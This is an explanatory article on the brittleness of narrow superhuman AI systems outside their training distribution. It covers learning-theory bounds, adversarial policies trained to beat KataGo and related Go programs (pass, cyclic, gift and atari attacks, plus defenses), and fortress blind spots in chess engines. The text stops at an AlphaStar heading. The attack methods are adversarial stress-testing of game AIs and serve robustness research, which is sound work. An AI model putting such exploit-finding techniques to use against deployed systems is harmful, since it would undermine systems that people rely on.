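# Brittleness of narrow superhuman systems outside their training distribution

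## What narrow, superhuman and out of distribution mean

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go or predicting the shape of a protein. Several narrow systems now outperform every human, or every earlier method, at their task. Some of them also fail badly on inputs unlike those in their training data, including a few that amateurs find easy. Researchers call this weakness brittleness. It matters in practice because wrong answers often do the most harm in unusual cases. A forecaster, for example, needs the weather model more on the day of a hurricane than on a mild day.

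### Narrow and superhuman

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines a narrow system by its "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". In this scheme, a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go, is narrow. So is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The line between narrow and general is a little artificial. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to treating generality as a two-way choice and proposed five levels of it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. Go programs and protein predictors sit near the narrow end on either scheme.

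"Superhuman" is harder to define. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls the term vague, since it could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any single human, or all of humanity working together. Morris and colleagues define it strictly, as outperforming 100% of humans. Their examples are AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish, and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games.

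The strict reading works well for Go, because people and programs can play each other. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and a later program, KataGo, beat ELF OpenGo. Nobody predicts a full protein structure unaided, so the sensible comparison for proteins is with the best earlier method. At CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict structures that are not yet public, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on a summed accuracy measure and the second-placed team scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. AI weather models are also superhuman in this second sense, because several beat the physics-based simulations that forecasters relied on before.

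Both senses of "superhuman" describe average performance over many games, proteins or forecast days, so we can't infer from the label how well a system performs on any particular kind of game, protein or day.

### What training makes small

A model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input with its correct answer $y$, and choose a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until the mean loss over the examples is small. The examples come from a training distribution $P$: the range of inputs from which developers drew them, together with how often each kind occurs. What developers hope to make small is the average loss over all of $P$:

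$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R_P(f)$ is the error rate. For AlphaFold, $P$ reflects the protein structures that laboratories have solved. KataGo generates its own examples, and its $P$ consists mostly of positions that arise when it plays against itself.

Learning theory has good results on when a low loss over the examples implies a low loss over the rest of $P$. They assume that the test inputs also come from $P$. In deployment the inputs come from some other distribution $Q$, with its own average loss $R_Q(f)$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as

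$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

where the last term is the price of the change. Training pushes down $R_P$. Nothing in the procedure touches $\Delta$.

$\Delta$ can be large even when a model makes no errors under $P$. Suppose the task is a yes/no question and some set of inputs $A$ never occurs under $P$ but does occur under $Q$. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds, whose correct answers are the same outside $A$ and opposite inside it. The training data are the same in both worlds, so training produces the same model. On each input in $A$, that model is right in one world and wrong in the other. The shares of new inputs that fall in $A$ and are answered wrongly in each world therefore add up to $Q(A)$, the share of new inputs that fall in $A$. So in at least one world, the model's error rate under $Q$ is $Q(A)/2$ or more. If all new inputs fall in $A$, a model with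 no errors under $P$ can be wrong on at least half of them.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a simple example. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel happens to be red every time. The data fit the rule "say what the animal is", but they also fit "say what the animal is if the pixel is red, and the opposite if it isn't". The two rules have identical training loss but give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow. No one would reasonably expect a real network to pick the second rule, but the standard theorems cannot exclude it.

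What about inputs that $P$ contains, only rarely? Here Aaronson and colleagues can say something definite, provided the correct answers themselves stay the same. Take every event with at least some minimum probability under $Q$, divide its probability under $P$ by its probability under $Q$, and let $\rho$ be the smallest ratio that results. An error rate above that minimum under $Q$ must then have shown up under $P$ at no less than $\rho$ times its size, which gives

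$$R_Q(f) \le \frac{R_P(f)}{\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at one thousandth, a system with a 0.1% error rate in training could still fail on every input afterwards. When $\rho$ is zero, which they concede is usual in practice, there is no bound.

Guarantees therefore need extra assumptions, and the obvious ones are too weak. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a proof that it is not enough to assume that only the frequencies of inputs change, while the rule linking input to answer stays fixed, and that some single model would do well on both distributions. The two sets of inputs must also be hard to tell apart, in a technical sense tied to the kind of model in use. Aaronson and colleagues reply that this last condition almost never holds in cases of interest, and that it fails even for the red pixel. They instead assume that the true rule and the learned rule each depend on only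 a few features of the input. Success then carries over whenever $P$ and $Q$ match on those features, even if they differ greatly elsewhere. Applying this result requires knowing which features the learned rule uses, and developers usually don't know this for a large neural network.

### Average case and worst case

Both $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are averages. Worst-case performance is performance on the inputs that are hardest for the system:

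$$W(f) = \sup_{x}\,\ell(f(x), y)$$

where the supremum runs over all valid inputs. A low $W$ would cap the average loss under every possible $Q$. A low $R_P$ caps nothing except itself. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) includes a two-line proof of how little it takes to expose the gap: mix a fraction $\eta$ of any failing input into the old distribution, and the failure rate is at least $\eta$, however good the system was before.

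But the literal worst case is a useless standard for a game like Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that no computer can play perfectly, so every program has weak spots. It is more informative to ask how hard they are to find and exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the worst case with three practical tests, which are whether anyone can provoke the program into a losing blunder that a human would avoid, how much computing it takes to train an opponent that beats it, and whether the weakness goes away when the program spends longer computing each move.

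A system's average performance can be much better than its worst case, as an invented example shows. Suppose a Go program makes 100 moves a game, blunders on 0.1% of ordinary positions, and loses whenever an opponent punishes a blunder. If the blunders occur at random, the chance of at least one in an ordinary game is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. Many opponents won't notice the blunder, so the program keeps an excellent record. But an opponent who can steer the program into positions where it blunders in 97 games out of 100 can win 97% of the time by punishing those blunders.

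The program has not changed, and it still blunders in only 0.1% of ordinary positions. Even in the lost games, only about one move in a hundred is a fatal blunder, so a tester who counted positions instead of games could miss the problem entirely. The 97% figure is close to a real result. Wang and colleagues trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though those opponents lose to human amateurs.

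### Four departures from the training data

An input is out of distribution for a model when it never or almost never occurs in the model's training distribution. Some papers use the phrase more loosely. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it to test data whenever the test and training distributions differ at all, and by that definition nearly every tool in daily use would be operating out of distribution. Within this looser sense, *Contextures* (2025) makes a useful distinction between new inputs that lie wholly outside the training distribution and inputs that only become more common than they were in training.

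Statisticians usually classify distribution shifts by whether the inputs, the answers, or the rule connecting them changes. Knowing where an unusual input came from is more helpful for judging a failure, because the source determines how often such inputs will occur.

An opponent may look for inputs outside the training distribution. The positions that beat KataGo are legal, but they rarely arise unless someone is aiming for them. How rare such inputs were in the past is a poor guide to how rare they will be, because they become common once people learn that they work.

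An experimenter may build an out-of-distribution input on purpose, to find out what a model relies on. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* describes tests of programs that predict how a protein and a smaller molecule, such as a drug, fit together. The experimenters altered the protein's binding site so that the molecule should no longer have fit well there, but the programs still tended to put it in the same place. Such results are good evidence about how a model reaches its answers, but much weaker evidence about how often its predictions will mislead a chemist, who may never work with such a protein.

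Nature can also produce a value more extreme than any in the training data. In a SIAM News article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe removing every hurricane of Category 3 or above from a weather model's training data and then testing the model on Category 5 storms, which it failed to forecast. The remaining data did include pressures just as low, but in storms outside the tropics, where pressure and wind are related differently, so the combination was new even though the pressures were not. When the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, though somewhat less well. Whether an input is out of distribution therefore depends on the whole training set, including examples from other regions.

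Last, the input may be a new kind of object even though each of its measurements is within the training range. Most proteins in AlphaFold's training data appear with one folded shape. Fold-switching proteins have two or more shapes for the same sequence, but the sequence itself doesn't look unusual.

These categories overlap. A protein that an experimenter has mutated heavily enough is arguably a new kind of object as well.

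### What counts as brittleness

Brittleness is a large loss of performance on valid out-of-distribution inputs in a system whose average performance is excellent. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), on military systems, uses "brittle" in much this sense and adds that such failures are harder to anticipate than mechanical ones. In research on chatbots, the word can also mean sensitivity to phrasing, which a model can have even on familiar questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that rewording questions without changing their meaning lowers language models' scores by up to about 21%.

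Brittleness differs from ordinary error. A Go program that blundered on 0.1% of positions, with no pattern to the blunders, would be imperfect but not brittle, because an opponent couldn't steer the game toward them. The errors in the invented example were a problem because they clustered in a region someone could find. Showing that a system is brittle therefore requires comparing its error rate on an identifiable class of inputs with its error rate on typical inputs.

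Some failures come from the limits of the available information. For example, no method can forecast the exact track of a storm many weeks ahead. A failure is not of this kind if any person or system does better from the same starting point. Sun and colleagues found that versions of the same model whose training data included strong storms did forecast the Category 5 hurricanes, so the necessary information was available. In Go, amateurs can defend the positions that KataGo loses, so missing information doesn't explain those losses either.

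The hardest distinction to draw is between brittleness and failure at a task the system was never meant to do. A chess engine that cannot play Go is not brittle. AlphaFold 2 is a harder case when it is given fold-switching proteins, which can take more than one shape. Its design assumes one structure per sequence, and *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* finds it unsurprising that the program, at standard settings, tends to return only the dominant shape. Leaving out the second shape can fairly be described as a limit of the design, but predicting a wrong shape for a valid sequence is a failure at the program's intended task. It remains a failure even if the program's confidence score drops, though whether the score drops matters a great deal to users.

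One suspected cause of brittleness is memorization, in which the model reproduces patterns tied to particular training examples where a general rule would give a different answer. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* that some of AlphaFold's successes on fold-switching proteins come from memorized training structures, not from having learned the energies that hold a protein in shape. Memorization is hard to detect because it does no harm inside the training distribution. A model that has memorized can have the same $R_P$ as one that has learned the rule, and the two can be distinguished only on inputs where the memorized pattern and the rule disagree.

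## KataGo and the opponents that beat it

KataGo is probably the clearest case of a superhuman system with a weakness that people can find, explain and exploit. Each attack is a legal game of Go, so it has a definite winner, and an expert can point to the losing move. Readers can follow the attacks if they know a few rules and roughly how the program chooses its moves.

### Go and how KataGo plays it

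Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. An empty point next to a stone is one of its liberties. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both at once but can place only one stone per turn. A group that its owner can no longer save is dead, even while its stones remain on the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

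KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates who will win. KataGo then runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of this exploration is a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how hard the program searches. From a position $x$ where KataGo is to move, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest score on

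$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions explored so far beyond that move, $\pi(c)$ is the move's policy probability, $S$ is the number of positions already explored, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have led to good positions, and the second favors moves with a high policy probability but little exploration so far. The search uses a mirrored rule at the opponent's turns and follows the move that is worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo generally plays the move it explored most.

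Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it relies on the network at every step. The policy output guides which moves the search explores, and the value output scores the resulting positions. If both are wrong about some kind of position, the search can need a great many visits to find the move that exposes the error.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional without search. It is superhuman beyond 128 visits, and they estimate that with 512 visits it is more than 600 rating points above the best human player.

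### Training an opponent for one program

An adversarial policy is a game-playing program trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. To make one, Wang and colleagues froze the strongest KataGo network available in 2022 so that it could no longer learn, then had a new program, the adversary, play about a million games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves in those games.

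The team had what security researchers call gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. The adversary's search needed this access because it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that learns by playing itself can use its own network to predict the other side's replies.

The adversary started from random parameters, so it would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned very little. The team therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the strongest version, they increased that version's search in stages up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary's network stayed small, and running it once takes roughly a fiftieth of the arithmetic needed to run KataGo's.

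### The pass attack

Training the first successful adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. KataGo loses because the scoring rules in use give it no points for areas where the adversary's stones still stand.

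Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. In a sample of 250 of them, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after playing its last stone. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

A human might well have passed too, because human players agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo would have won by that custom, and some observers suspected that it was following human etiquette. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off its options for human-style endings and used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a computer-Go standard that scores the board as it stands. KataGo receives the rules as part of its input and had trained under this version at least as often as under any other, though its creator, David Wu, put this share of its training at between a few percent and 20%.

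That is a good answer to the objection that the test was unfair. Still, the pass attack exposes an error about when to stop playing and reveals little about how KataGo handles stones. The attack is also fragile and fails completely once KataGo uses 32 visits.

The team then barred KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves lay inside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 of its games against the patched program. But the patch could also force KataGo to move when it should pass, as in a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched KataGo, though it lost to the original.

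### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a much more serious result. Training the new adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single GPU. They estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later estimated KataGo's training compute more carefully and lowered the share to 10%.

An expert on the team went through one game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

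The adversary opened badly. Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, had an estimated chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary began a small square group in one quadrant of the board. Any experienced player would call this group dead. Elsewhere the adversary stayed close to the edges and left the center to KataGo, whose stones gradually surrounded the small group.

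Starting at move 74, the adversary took more than a hundred moves to build a second enclosure outside KataGo's surrounding stones. Meanwhile, KataGo linked those stones into a ring around the adversary's dead-looking group, so the ring had enemy stones both inside and outside it.

Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with any of several simple moves and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, after which both the ring and the game were lost, although play continued for another 109 moves.

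In most such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. Few such rings appeared in KataGo's self-play training, and Wu suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties several times.

The adversary is not a skilled player even at its specialty. In each of ten games that it lost, it had built the ring or all but one stone of it. In four of those games, it could have captured the ring but failed to.

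The adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The patched version did little better, losing 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. With a million visits per move, KataGo lost 82% of 50 games. With 10 million, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72% of another 50. Samples of 50 have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but it is clear enough that KataGo lost more often than it won.

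More search helps, up to a point. The team's expert collected ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had trained against heavy search and learned to set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six in the games at low search. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each, and it chose a losing move in all five.

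### Other programs and human players

The cyclic adversary also played Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, to test whether its attack worked only on KataGo. It received no further training, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

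The attack transferred far better when people played it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on the online server KGS, where it was then the strongest bot. He even won after giving that bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would expect to beat any opponent, human or machine.

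Pelrine's method was to place a small group for the program to surround, enclose the resulting ring from outside, and make the ring's capture certain before the program defended it. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is a closed commercial program from Tencent, so a weakness found in open software can also be used against a closed system.

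The adversary lost twice to a member of the team who was new to Go, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then put it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than a human's, which may have weakened its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have made much difference.

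### Three defenses

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of removing the weakness: training on hand-picked positions, repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a different kind of neural network. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, with each adversary searching 600 visits per move. The last column below compares the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

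| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's compute as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-picked positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-picked positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-picked positions | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such positions | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
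| KataGo, May 2024, more such positions | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, "atari" | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Hand-picked positions.** In December 2022, Wu introduced his own defense, starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Wu spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties.

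KataGo's adversarial training worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when it searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and its win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits rose to 47%. The adversary improved slowly enough that they thought much more adversarial training of KataGo might make attacking it take too much compute to be practical.

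Later results don't support that. KataGo's December 2023 network had received over three times as much of this training, but Tseng and colleagues still beat it with a new cyclic adversary. They also found a different kind of attack, called the gift attack.

In a gift game, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, playing as if it could capture one stone in return. Go's superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that the rule blocks KataGo's recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. The network's inputs include both the superko rule and the points the rule forbids, so the necessary information was available.

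KataGo's developer offered an explanation for the gift attack in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research on the forum LessWrong. The superko rule changes the right move in only a tiny fraction of positions, and shapes like the gift come up in ordinary games, where they are harmless. When the developer switched between versions of the superko rule in the gift positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The mistake plays out within two or three moves, so search corrects it fairly easily, and the attack's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

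In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took an older cyclic adversary and trained it for 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. It learned to build a bigger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

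Hand-picking positions takes an expert's time and covers only attacks someone has already seen. Tseng and colleagues automated the process over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate leveled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training, and the rest was ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength.

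After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to them when it used a moderate amount of search. It still lost to the adversary trained against its final version. The winning attacks were all cyclic, but the rings varied in size and in the stones inside them. A human who can beat one variant can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo's training against one variant carried over poorly to the next.

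An adversary might have benefited from training alongside the defense, so the team also trained one without access to the defense's intermediate versions. This adversary learned what the team calls the atari attack, after the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many such stones around a large ring of KataGo's stones, then threatens to cut the ring at one of its joints. KataGo protects the joint and loses the entire ring, which it could have saved by capturing one of the adversary's vulnerable stones.

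The defense worked much better against two of the adversaries when KataGo searched more. The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and its training stalled at that level. A third adversary, which opens by passing several times, fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. Tseng and colleagues interpret these results cautiously. The original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, and the adversary from the ninth round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness exists at high search too.

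The protection made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the hardened version. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while learning to stop them took 282.

KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks probably all use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is alive, and that this test would fail on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it should resist these attacks better if convolution is the cause.

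Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch through self-play, using 563 GPU-days. It reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits per move and won two of three games against professionals with more visits. The game it lost was decided by an intricate opening that KataGo had also misplayed until its developer manually added positions from that opening to its training.

The transformer had the same weakness with rings. The original cyclic adversary, with no new training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The team also built a position on an 11 × 11 board that is a win for Black, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone so that the ring no longer closed, White's average dropped to 1.7%, correctly favoring Black.

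This is good evidence that convolution isn't the cause, though a much deeper transformer might still behave differently. It is poor evidence of how little compute someone would need to attack a transformer. Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer, because it built on an adversary made for KataGo, which took much more compute to train. The extra training alone took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer.

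More worryingly, Tseng and colleagues also found that both the transformer and a small convolutional network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger at Go during training.

Pelrine also reproduced attacks on the defended programs, with results that partly match the table. The December 2023 cyclic attack took him more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits, and he managed the gift attack only when KataGo played without search. But the version with the larger ring worked on his third try against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and he found the transformer the easiest to beat. The defenses made some attacks hard for a human to carry out but left at least one fairly easy.

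### Whether "superhuman" is still the right word

Tseng and colleagues cite a LessWrong post titled "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs". The strict definition of superhuman, taken literally, supports that title, because a program that outperforms 100% of humans should not lose 14 games out of 15 to one of them.

The case for calling KataGo superhuman rests on ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated $R_A$ should beat a player rated $R_B$ with probability

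$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 600 points means that the best human should win about 3% of games. The formula gives each player a single number, and it works only if results line up in a single order. Here they don't. The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat the novice. No set of ratings can fit all four results. The 600-point lead is still a sound prediction for opponents who play more or less normal Go, and top professionals who do so still lose.

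KataGo's defenders can fairly say that the contest is lopsided, because a frozen program can't learn from its losses, while its opponents can practice against it for as long as they like. Nobody can play a million games against a frozen copy of a human champion, so we don't know what weaknesses that would reveal in people.

Tseng and colleagues get around much of this problem by checking for blunders that a human would avoid. They imagine an observer who knows everything about the game picking a moment and asking a person of ordinary skill to choose the next few moves in the program's place, without hindsight. The program fails if the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. They call a program that passes "human-robust", but every program they tested fails. In the cyclic games, an amateur would do better just by capturing the small group inside the ring before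 the ring itself is captured.

KataGo is superhuman in nearly all positions that arise in ordinary games, but it plays worse than an amateur in certain positions that an opponent can deliberately create.

### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the team's modified software could not yet run them, so it is unknown how well these networks would hold up against a newly trained adversary. The weakness persisted through every earlier gain in strength, so greater strength alone is no reason for confidence. Another group's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer is slightly more promising. Tseng and colleagues report that it handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though it still got some wrong.

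Researchers still use KataGo as a reference. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to measure tension on the board, with 100 visits for its main evaluations. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) treats KataGo's output at 2,000 visits as the correct answers for roughly 69,000 positions from games that people submitted for review.

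This is reasonable for ordinary games, since closed rings are rare in them and KataGo's judgment is otherwise better than any human's. But neither setting would reliably catch a mistake about a ring. The May 2024 network lost three in four games against the larger-ring attack even when it used twice as many visits as the higher setting.

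## Human-found weaknesses in chess, StarCraft and Dota programs

People learned the cyclic attack on KataGo by studying the games of an attacking program. In chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2, people have found weaknesses without such a program. A blind spot is a kind of situation in which the same approach keeps beating the program. A single win is little evidence of one, because even a program that wins 99% of its games sometimes loses.

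### Chess engines and fortresses

Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) are open-source chess engines, both far stronger than any person. In 2025 Stockfish beat Leela in the final of a major engine championship with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Stockfish also won the next season, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

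The best-known weakness of chess engines involves fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer pieces has arranged them so that the opponent can't break through. The game then ends in a draw, either by repetition or after each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a well-known example. White's pieces are in capitals, and it is White's turn:

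```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has a king (K) and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen (q), two rooks (r), three bishops (b) and five pawns, a lead of 29 points by the usual count. But Black's queen, rooks and pawns have no legal moves, because other pieces block them. Black's king can't move either, since the only empty square next to it is b7, which White's pawn on c6 attacks.

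That leaves the three bishops, which all stand on dark squares and can only move to other dark squares. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them. White's king can move back and forth between e2 and d3, which are also light, and no bishop can ever check it there. White can't win as long as a bishop guards c7, the next square on the c6 pawn's way to becoming a queen. White has seven legal moves. The four king moves draw, while capturing either rook or pushing the c6 pawn frees Black's pieces and loses.

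A person can see that this blocked position is a draw without calculating long sequences of moves. An engine searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches, and in ordinary games a lead of 29 points nearly always wins. The draw under the 50-move rule is 100 single moves away. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on LessWrong, describes a similar blocked position in which Stockfish shows a winning score until the 50-move draw comes within reach of its search.

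In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues collected 53 fortresses and related positions, including many variations on Penrose's. They counted a position as solved if the engine's estimate of the result after searching was within 0.25 of the right answer, where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 15 solved 57% and the older Stockfish 8 solved 32%. AlphaZero solved 45%.

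A web version of Stockfish correctly scored Penrose's position as a draw when Zahavy and colleagues left Black only one of its three bishops, but got it wrong when they left two. The second bishop is as useless as the first, so the engine's evaluation seems to have depended on the material count.

They also let a smaller AlphaZero practice by playing games from some of the positions, without showing it the answers. It then solved 15 of 17 new positions when the practice set included close variations of them, but only 2 of those 17 when they left out Penrose's position and all its variations. AlphaZero had apparently learned about particular blockades and not about fortresses in general.

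An engine can misjudge a fortress without losing, though. Datta, in *CHESS#1244*, pointed out in 2017 that engines rate Penrose's position as lost for White and still defend it perfectly. The error is more likely to matter when the engine is ahead, because it may steer into a dead draw that it scores as a win. This may have happened in an April 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela, which McShane (2025) describes in *Man and machine*. Stockfish scored its position as an almost certain win. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, and Stockfish played on for 85 more moves before the game ended in a draw. McShane says that people can easily see why Stockfish, playing White, could not break through.

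Human players misjudge fortresses too. McShane's other example is a 1970 game in which Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight. His opponent took the queen at once, although waiting would have won, and could never break through.

It is unclear how much of this weakness remains. The Stockfish team claims in its announcement of version 18, released in 2026, that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but gives no figures. The announcement of version 19 reports a further gain of up to 44 rating points and does not mention fortresses. Peter Martan tried a difficult composed draw on Leela and a development version of Stockfish in March 2026, in the forum thread *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* (Corbit, 2026). Both chose the right first move, but Stockfish's score did not show a draw until White's eighth move, and Leela's did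 not until the tenth. That draw depends on a long tactical sequence, so it is a harder test than a simple blockade.

The weakness is therefore probably smaller in Stockfish than it was in 2023, but it is unclear by how much. There is less evidence on Leela, and it is mixed. Leela found the fortress in the April 2025 game, but according to the LessWrong post, it did no better than Stockfish on the post's blocked position.

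The fortress weakness has survived many rounds of engine improvement partly because it hardly affects results. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) calls very large disagreements between the two engines "quite rare" in recent finals. A commenter on the LessWrong post explains that every change to Stockfish has to pass a test of games between versions of the engine, and that detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra code. The developers are improving average performance, which fortresses are too rare to affect.

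The weakness also doesn't give people a practical way to win. A player first has to reach a fortress against an opponent that outplays them everywhere else, and even then they only draw. In 2025 a version of Leela tuned to play without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in fast online games. Nakamura may not have been aiming for blocked positions, but the result still contrasts sharply with KataGo's loss to a person despite starting nine stones ahead.

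### AlphaStar and its league

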